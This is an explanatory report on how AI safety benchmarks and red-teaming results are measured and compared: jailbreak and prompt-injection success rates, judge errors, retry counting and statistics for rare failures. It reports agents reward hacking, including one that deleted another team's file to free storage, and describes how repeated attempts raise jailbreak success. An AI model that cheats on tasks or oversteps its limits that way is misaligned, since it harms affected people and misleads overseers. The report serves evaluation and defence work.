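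Even when the harms are agreed, combining the results into one score requires judgement. The index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. If the score were an ordinary average in which refusals counted double, an assistant that refused 94% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score about 89. One that refused every request would still score 67.

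### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, tries to keep its benchmarks supplied with new attacks. It has held 19 public contests since September 2024, in which people attack anonymized models, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. It uses attacks from these contests in its benchmarks, keeps the benchmark items private, and publishes the scores on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker launched at the start of December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

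The contests filter out many attacks that don't work. In one tally on the tracker, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%, and only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants managed even one successful attack. A company that hired a few testers for a week would be unlikely to collect a comparable set of attacks.

The tracker's headline figures for three models released in November 2026 are as follows. Lower is better in every column.

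| Model | Chemical misuse: chance that one attack attempt succeeds | Biological misuse: chance that one attack attempt succeeds | Reward hacking: average share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The two misuse columns come from jailbreaks, in single messages or longer conversations, that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% means that about one attempt in 18 gets past its safeguards. The figure doesn't measure the share of ordinary users who receive such help, or whether the help would get anyone closer to a weapon.

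Reward hacking happens when an agent, without any attacker involved, takes a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the job properly, or crosses a line it shouldn't in order to finish. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and the published figure is the average over the scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 62.8%.

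These averages can hide large differences between scenarios. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models, and so would an agent that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company planning to use an agent for something like that one scenario would want to know which it was. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 also runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores doesn't mean much, though the difference between 4% and 60% is clear.

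The ranking changes with the hazard. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the lowest attack success rates for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), and the highest for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%). These percentages are the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds, so they are not on the same scale as the misuse columns above. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, 94.3% over 15 attacks would correspond to about 17% for one.

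All the misuse scores for a new model share a limitation that comes from reusing attacks. Contestants probably developed most of them against earlier models, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% shows mainly how well it withstands other models' problems. The same contestants might do considerably better with a week to work on GPT-6.2 Astra itself. Gray Swan's contests do give people that kind of opportunity with recent models, and in the one that ended on November 27, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. (These rates include every beginner's failed guess, so they can't go in the same table either.)

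Gray Swan also sells testing to the kind of company it ranks. In *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet*, it advertises private red-teaming by top performers from the contests, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers AI developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a developer publishes about a model. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. That deals with the most obvious worry, that a developer could buy a better score.

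Gray Swan also markets a continuous supply of attacks for use in safety training. Even if it never sells a benchmark item, a customer that trains on attacks by the same people might do better on the benchmark than a rival that doesn't. It is unclear whether this has happened. Outsiders also can't inspect the private items to judge their quality, so they have to rely on Gray Swan's description.

### How safety benchmarks wear out

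Developers rightly train their models against known attacks. The company in the phishing example would be negligent if it ignored 50 prompts that it knew produced fake bank emails. But its score goes up whether the assistant has become better at recognising fraud or only at recognising those 50 prompts. The ten hidden variants help distinguish between the two. If the repaired assistant refuses 49 of the 50 familiar prompts but only four of the ten hidden ones, it has mostly learned to recognise the familiar prompts.

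A developer can also train on a benchmark without meaning to. People copy public test items into papers, websites and code repositories, and developers gather training text from all three. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and four of the five tests in the Artificial Analysis index are public too. Leaks affect capability tests as well. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason. Secrecy only slows leaks, however, because testing a closed model means sending the prompts to its developer's servers, where the developer could in principle store them.

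When all the leading models refuse nearly everything in a fixed test, their scores also can't show which is safest or whether any of them is improving. With 60 prompts, the gap between 100% and 98.3% is a single reply. The production variants of GPT-6.2 Astra had already reached a 100% refusal rate on SecureBio's DNA-screening benchmark.

A safety benchmark can still be worth running after models reach the top score, perhaps more so than a capability test that every model passes. The drop to 2.1% stood out because earlier models had always scored 100%. A company could reasonably keep an old test for years to detect similar drops, provided it stops quoting the score as evidence that its safeguards are strong.

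Old attacks are a poor guide to how safeguards will hold up against a determined attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the defences they examined had done well on fixed sets of attacks but failed against attackers who adapted to the defences. A good score on a fixed set is therefore better read as a best case, since a determined attacker can start with the known attacks and then try new ones.

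### The case for benchmarks

Red-teaming should not replace benchmarks, because its results are hard to compare across models. Suppose one team spends a week on the phishing company's assistant and reports 12 failures, while another spends a month on a competitor's and reports 30. These counts don't show which assistant is safer. A fair comparison would need equally skilled testers with the same hours, tools, instructions and judge. Even then, what the testers learned on the first assistant would help them with the second, so the order would matter. A benchmark avoids most of these problems because every model gets the same prompts.

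In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues complained mainly about the lack of such comparisons. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but as of March 2024 developers and testers were using only 12 of them on the most advanced models. Companies that reported safety results generally chose a narrow set of tests, and different companies chose different ones, so a customer could find reassuring results for two products and still be unable to compare them.

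Some newer benchmark designs include attacks in a controlled comparison. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures the share of acceptable responses with and without jailbreaks, uses the same judges for both, and reports the difference as a "resilience gap". An assistant that falls from 94% to 71% under attack has a gap of 23 points. Readers need the original scores as well as the gap, because an assistant that falls from 75% to 65% has a smaller gap but gives more unacceptable responses in both conditions.

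The research organisation FAR.AI has instead compared models by the cost of a successful attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes attacking four models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This seems more useful than comparing scores on old prompts, since real attackers also have to spend money. The comparison depends on FAR.AI having tried equally hard with all four models.

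Test conditions can also differ between models given identical prompts. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs downloadable models on its own machines without separate safety filters. A motivated attacker would probably use each kind the same way. But the index therefore compares some models with whatever protection their developers' services provide and others without separate filters, so a business that runs a downloadable model behind good filters may be safer than the ranking suggests.

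Companies also choose between fixed and flexible testing when they pick software. A CSET survey of 23 red-teaming resources separates benchmark-style tools from flexible test frameworks. Benchmark-style tools come with their own prompts and a built-in threat model. Nvidia's Garak, for example, centres on prompt injection. These tools are convenient and can run many tests at once, but they can't use new attack methods until a developer adds them, and many no longer have an active developer. Flexible frameworks, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, provide the software for running tests, but the team has to supply the prompts and write the code.

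The phishing company could run Garak right away, but it would learn very little about fake bank emails and more about prompt injection. Inspect would let it test exactly what it worries about, but someone would have to build the test first. Neither tool would necessarily give it an adaptive red team, because most tools of both kinds send prompts chosen in advance. More than half of the tools also used AI judges, and the survey found no assurance in any tool's documentation that those judges were reliable.

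The company could use Inspect to run its 60 prompts on every version, which would free its fraud investigators to look for failures the prompts don't cover. When they find one, somebody can write new variants and add them to the set. The company should still report the original 60 separately, because otherwise a fall in the score might only mean that the test had become harder.

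## What an attack success rate measures

Suppose the phishing company tests its assistant against 60 fraudulent goals and its judge counts 15 as achieved, while a competitor reports 24 out of 60 for its own product. The attack success rates are 25% and 40%. These rates accurately describe the two tests, but the company wants to conclude that its assistant is safer, which is a claim about all the fraud people might attempt, including attempts that neither test contained.

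In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that published attack success rates often can't support the comparisons drawn from them. They draw a parallel with medical trials. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years and 40% on the old one do, calling the new treatment better still assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial and that three-year survival is the right outcome to measure. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would not be valid. People comparing attack success rates make much the same mistake fairly often.

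### The estimate and what it estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a more statistical kind of threat model than the ones red teams usually write. It has three parts:

- The success criterion determines which replies count as undesirable, as an ideal expert would decide it.
- The distribution of attack goals specifies which harmful requests matter and how common each one is.
- The conditions cover everything else that governs the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources.

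The company in the phishing example might define a success as an email that would fool a bank's customers, the goals as whatever novice fraudsters would ask for, and the conditions as one evening with the public version of the assistant.

Once the company has also decided how many tries each goal gets, these choices define the probability that an attacker achieves a goal drawn from that distribution. The company can't observe this probability directly because it has 60 prompts instead of the full distribution, and a fallible judge instead of an ideal expert. The observed attack success rate is an estimate of that probability.

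Two observed attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: comparing the underlying probabilities would make sense if we knew them exactly. The second is measurement validity: each observed rate is a good estimate of its underlying probability. Running more prompts reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the two tests measure different things or if the judge makes systematic mistakes.

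A precise success criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A program could measure undesirable behaviour perfectly under this definition.

Studies can reasonably use different criteria for a successful attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of AI judges, human labellers looked for compliance, so they could count malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used one judge that also scored how specific and convincing a reply was. Measuring compliance suits a company that wants to know whether its refusal training worked, while the second criterion is closer to what a fraud investigator cares about.

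Judges can also disagree about partial successes, so two success rates can differ even when the agent's behavior is the same. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports two judges' verdicts on the same 14,560 runs, in which an AI agent faced planted instructions. The judges nearly agreed on how often the attacks fully succeeded (5.6% and 5.3%), but with partial compliance included, the rates were 7.6% and 12.6%.

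### How many tries make a success

Researchers usually report "attack success rate" as the share of goals achieved, although the term suggests the share of attacks that succeed. The two can differ because testers may try many attacks on one goal. Suppose the phishing company's testers choose ten fraudulent goals and try each of five disguises once on every goal. Of the 50 attempts, 12 succeed. The testers could calculate three different success rates from these results.

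| What the testers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 12 of 50, or 24% |
| Goals achieved with the single most effective disguise | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Goals achieved with at least one disguise | 7 of 10, or 70% |

Researchers have published versions of all three as "attack success rate", and they don't use the more specific names consistently either. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for the second rule and another used it for the third.

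Repeating an identical prompt also raises the rate, because a language model's replies vary. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A researcher could report the same attack on the same model as 1% or 98% effective.

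In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their attack had a success rate of 0.89 against Meta's Llama 2, compared with 0.31 for an established attack. Their attack drew 392 replies for each goal, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge, while the established attack drew only one reply. Because of this difference, the two rates can't show whether their attack was better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 versions of each prompt that the established attack had generated along the way.

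In a rerun of part of the experiment, the success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% under most model settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply as the settings made the replies more varied. This can happen because the single-try rate is an average across goals, and the same average can result from different patterns of success. Suppose the single-try rate across ten goals is 20%. If attacks always succeed on two of the goals and never on the other eight, the share of goals achieved is still 20% after 49 tries. If attacks succeed a fifth of the time on each goal, it is practically certain that all ten will have been achieved at least once after 49 tries.

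Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured this spread for individual attacks in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against an application built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. Trying each attack only once would have labelled some weak attacks as successes and some strong ones as failures. They argue that reliable attacks matter more because an attacker with limited time is more likely to discover them.

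Generous counting can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. In 2024, Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests, allowing about 50 tries per request. The best method had a success rate of 0.88 against a small Llama 2 model. Their baseline was the same requests without a jailbreak, but with only one try each. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries each, the success rate was 0.83, higher than for most of the 17 methods. They used a different judge and an unusually random sampling setting, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 doesn't mean much. But their result does suggest that anyone reporting a best-of-50 success rate should first check the rate for plain requests given 50 tries each.

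Nguyen and colleagues found that giving attacks unequal numbers of tries can reverse their ranking. Originally, one attack could draw up to 25 replies per goal and another only one, and the first attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher. When both could draw at most five, it was 50 points lower. The researchers also changed how the first attack searched for prompts in the second comparison, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The experiment used 50 requests and a small, old model.

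None of this makes best-of-many counting wrong. A real attacker can try again, and a company worried about determined attackers would be foolish to rely on a single-try rate. A novice who gives up after two refusals is a different case. The number of tries should follow from the conditions in the threat model, and it has to be the same for both systems, or the comparison is between two-year and three-year survival again. (Testers can also report the effort that a success took, as FAR.AI did with the cost of attacks.)

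### Prompts that aren't harmful

The list of prompts has to represent the distribution of attack goals, and sometimes does so poorly. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 categories. Even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of these prompts "succeeded" on a single try, depending on the model. In some categories the figure was between 80% and 94%.

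Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many weren't harmful. One prompt in the adult content category was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" There is nothing wrong with answering this, but the test counts the answer as a failure.

They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the policy that OpenAI probably had in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many of the prompts were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, such as write scripts for a campaign, and lacked the details it would need to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban, but the rate may be due more to the prompts than to the models.

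Comparisons between categories are weak for a related reason: nobody calibrates how difficult the prompts are. If an assistant fails on 30% of fraud prompts and 10% of hate speech prompts, it may be worse at handling fraud, or the fraud prompts may have been trickier. The comparison would be sounder if both sets were samples of what real users ask, because the rates would then describe how often the assistant misbehaves in practice.

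Harmful prompts can also be uninformative if no model gives a harmful reply to them. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes 6,000 prompts, of which 53% were labeled malicious. Only 509 of the 6,000 drew a harmful reply from at least one of seven models. If a tester kept only those 509, the failure rate of every model that had failed at least once would rise nearly twelvefold, although no model had changed. Both versions of the test could be useful, but neither rate means much unless the reader knows how the tester chose the prompts.

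One score may also combine several different tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four parts of HELM Safety that seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Models passed between 92% and 94% of the prompts in three of the parts, including the one built from attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers, so those parts no longer distinguished between models. Models passed 67% of the prompts in the fourth part, HarmBench.

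The researchers then tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which of 81 models passed which of HarmBench's 398 usable prompts. They fitted statistical models to some of the results and used them to predict the rest. A statistical model with three separate tendencies (for direct requests, requests that come with background material, and requests for copyrighted text) predicted better than any with one. Its prediction error was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-tendency model.

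Of the 398 prompts, 100 ask for copyrighted text. An assistant that always supplies that text but refuses everything else passes 298 prompts, or 75%. An assistant that refuses all 100 of those requests but helps with 100 of the others, which include cybercrime and chemical weapons, gets the same score. A buyer who saw only the two scores would have no reason to prefer the first assistant. Stewart and colleagues caution that their result holds for this particular group of models.

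### When the judge is wrong

Even with well-chosen prompts and equal numbers of tries, the judge can make two equally safe systems look different by missing real successes or counting failed attacks as successes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

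Let a be the true probability of success, with one try per goal. Real successes make up a share a of the results, and the judge counts TPR × a of them. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − a) of those. The attack success rate that the test should show on average is the sum:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. For 100 goals per system, the numbers are as follows.

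| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts by mistake | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Assistant A looks safer by 14 percentage points only because of the judge's errors. The judge misses some successful attacks on A and counts some failed attacks on B as successes. This can happen even when the same judge scores both assistants and has the same overall accuracy on each.

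Judges behave differently with different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did this with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

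The most extensive check of judges against human labels is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which covers 6,642 replies from four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' average accuracy was little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One widely used judge correctly labeled 45% of one model's replies to plain requests and 58% of another's. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false positives.

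The title overstates how bad judges are in general. The researchers had people label only replies that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy over a whole test would be considerably higher. The false positives still matter, because an attack success rate counts flagged replies. Asking several judges does not reliably help, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

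Three automated judges in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues disagreed even more. The first searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without them as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model with written scoring instructions. For one of the eight attacks, they gave success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%, respectively. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request, which explains much of the 96.0% rate.

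No judge was always the strictest. For another attack, the success rate was 0% when judged by the classifier and 37.3% when judged by the language model. The researchers had no human labels for these replies, so they couldn't tell which judge was most accurate.

False positives inflate the attack success rate much more when each goal gets many tries. Suppose an assistant never gives a harmful reply, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies at random. With one try per goal, the measured attack success rate is 1%. With 100 tries, the chance of at least one false positive per goal is 1 − 0.99^100, so the measured rate is about 63%.

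A stricter counting rule can reduce the effect of a judge's inconsistent verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked a judge for ten verdicts and counted a success only when all ten were "harmful". This lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. There was no drop when the judge's randomness was switched off, so the judge's inconsistency caused it. The experiment used only ten prompts, so one prompt could change a rate by ten percentage points.

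Requiring unanimity also discards real successes. If a judge recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recognise the reply ten times in a row only about 60% of the time, so the rule would discard about two in five real successes. Unanimity also doesn't filter out a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Correcting for the judge

If testers know how often the judge errs, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true probability:

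a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for assistant A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for assistant B. Both equal 0.5, as they should. With assistant B's judge, an observed rate of 30% would correspond to no real successes.

In practice, testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have labelled. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. They estimate that with a judge as good as assistant B's and an observed rate of 30%, testers need about 200 labelled replies to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited test prompts.

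The correction works badly with a poor judge. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the corrected rate.

Correcting an attack success rate for the judge's errors can also go wrong if testers estimate the judge's error rates on one system and apply them to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrates this using exam questions instead of attacks. On biology questions, one model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than another's, but a judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with a shared set of error rates put it 33 points lower, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference. A different method, with separate labels for each model, correctly put the first model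 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

Labelling replies separately for each combination of model and attack takes a lot of work. With five models and eight attacks, getting 200 labelled replies per combination would mean people reading 8,000 replies, more than *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes in total. A company that releases a new model every few weeks is unlikely to do this each time. It could label replies only for the comparisons that affect a decision, and describe its other rates as rough.

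### What testers should report

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for comparing attack success rates. Testers should state clearly what they are measuring, for instance by writing out the three-part threat model. They should define the underlying probabilities precisely enough to show that comparing them makes sense and supports the intended claim. They should check that complying with each prompt would count as a failure under their own criterion. Finally, they should report the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack where the rates could differ, and apply a statistical correction if the differences are large.

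Readers can seldom make these corrections afterwards, because papers often leave it unclear how the researchers calculated the rate, and the published code may omit that step too. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. If testers save every prompt, reply and verdict, others can at least recount the results under a different rule.

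Measuring the same thing sometimes requires different procedures. A company that tests for toxic speech in English and French needs different prompts, and perhaps different judges, for each language, but it needs one definition of toxic speech that covers both.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming from the recommendations when it looks for examples of undesirable behaviour without trying to measure how common that behaviour is. Such exercises only show that the behaviour can occur, so they don't need a distribution of attack goals. The exemption no longer applies if the company in the phishing example claims that its assistant is safer because its fraud investigator succeeded 12 times this month, down from 20 last month.

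## What a clean test result says about rare failures

Suppose the fraud investigator in the phishing example tries for another month and gets no fake bank emails. Whether the company can announce that it has fixed the problem depends on how the investigator chose the attempts and how rare a failure has to be before the company stops worrying about it. Testers make thousands of attempts, or occasionally a million, while people send popular language models billions of requests a day. A failure can therefore be too rare to appear in testing and still happen daily after release. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people ran AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

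### The rule of three

A random sample of ordinary use is the easiest case to analyse. The company picks 1,000 real requests at random, has the new assistant answer them, and finds no failures. Let p be the true share of requests on which the assistant fails. If the requests are independent, the chance of finding no failures in all 1,000 is (1 − p)^1000.

The company wants to know how large p could be before a clean result becomes implausible, which by convention means a chance below 5%. That limit is where (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives 1,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/1,000. The same steps work for any number of trials n:

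95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new kinds of operation. The paper gave the rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the assistant's failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The table shows results for failures of different rarity.

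| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests | Chance of at least one in a million uses | Clean tests needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Practically 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Practically 100% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | 3 million |

The 63% in the bottom row is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000. If the assistant handles a million requests a day, the one-in-a-million failure has a 99.9% chance of happening at least once within a week.

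The situations that a model most needs to handle well can be rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. That is about 490,000 people, yet a random sample of 1,000 users has about an even chance of including none of them. A clean result from such a sample might provide no evidence of how the model treats people in crisis.

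The rule also works for subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this for drug trials, where researchers may want separate limits by age or sex. If only 50 of the company's 1,000 requests were in French, the upper bound for French requests is 3/50, or 6%.

However, an upper bound is a poor best guess. Suppose the company checks the same 1,000 replies for 20 kinds of harm and finds none. If it treats 0.3% as the rate of each and adds them up, it will plan for failures in 6% of replies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later calculations. It recommends combining the clean result with whatever else is known. If the company's last three assistants each failed about once in 5,000 requests, for example, its estimate should take that into account.

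OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit of an unusually large sample, about 700,000 real ChatGPT replies from the weeks after the release of GPT-5.4. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of any new kind at about one reply in 233,000. The researchers claimed only that no new kind was more common than about one in 35,000, because they assumed that the audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times and allowed for up to ten new kinds. A misbehaviour just below their limit would still appear more than 20 times in every million replies.

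### Why the rule doesn't apply to red-teaming

A fraud investigator who makes 1,000 failed attempts can't use the rule of three, because red-team attempts are neither random nor independent.

Red-team requests aren't a random sample, because the investigator picks ones that seem likely to work. The failure rate on them could be far higher than the rate in ordinary use, and the two rates could move in opposite directions from one model to the next. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On the prompts about violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe replies rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1, while in real use the rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next. The rate on the difficult prompts moved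 in the same direction as the real rate in seven of them. When the new model wrote the next reply in a random sample of earlier conversations, the resulting rate moved in the same direction as the real one in 12.

The attempts aren't independent, because each builds on earlier ones. Suppose the investigator's 1,000 attempts consist of 20 ideas with 50 variations each, and the assistant resists either all variations of an idea or none. The investigator has then run closer to 20 tests than 1,000. With 20 clean independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. Even that bound covers only the kinds of ideas this investigator has, so a tester with a different background might quickly find a failure.

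Automated red-teaming has the same problem on a larger scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) says that steering towards prompts that work "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation" of the results. The attack program in *CART* (2026) spent most of its tests on two kinds of failure because they kept yielding useful variants, and the paper cautions that this share does not estimate how common those failures are in the real world.

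Computer security researchers have argued for years about a similar question in fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and waiting for a crash. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a program that survives 300 hours of fuzzing and concludes that it is unclear what to believe about the flaws that remain. *STADS* (2018) is more hopeful. It treats fuzzing like a biologist's search for new species, and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal something new from how often the search still turns up things seen only once.

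*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) argues that how often a testing tool finds a bug has no bearing on how often users will. It takes the formula used to estimate a fuzzer's chance of finding a new bug and applies it to reports from beta testers, who use the software as customers would. If 12 of 400 reports describe a defect that nobody else reported, the chance that the next report describes an unseen defect is about 12/400, or 3%. This estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 reports, the true figure was higher than the estimate almost half the time. A red team could use the formula to decide whether more testing of the same kind is worthwhile, but not to tell customers how safe they are, because red-teamers don't use the system as customers do.

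A clean red-team result is still some evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how likely the team was to find a serious weakness if there was one. Suppose the company thought before testing that there was a 50% chance of such a weakness. If a month of expert testing would find it 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 17%. If the test was an hour of casual prompting that would find it 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 49%. Companies seldom know how likely their tests are to find a weakness, which is the main reason "our red team found nothing" is such weak evidence of safety.

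### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely the assistant was to fail. A request that it refuses 99 times in 100 is more worrying than one it refuses 999,999 times in a million, although it would probably pass a single test of either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, uses such differences to forecast failures that testing hasn't yet produced.

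They start from a request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour in question. From these probabilities they define two kinds of risk for a deployment with n requests:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n requests. It indicates how well the most effective request works.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n replies shows the behaviour, with one reply per request. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities.

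Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the worst-query risk is only 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. If the line has slope a and intercept b, the score that one request in n will exceed is

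score(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The slope is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the forecast score by the same amount.

Suppose, for example, that the line puts the top 1 in 100 requests at an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the top 1 in 1,000 at one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under this method it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The top 1 in 10,000 requests would then work about 0.2% of the time, and the top 1 in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A company that tested 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly get a clean result, but the forecast implies that someone who sends 100,000 will probably find one that works about once in 60 tries.

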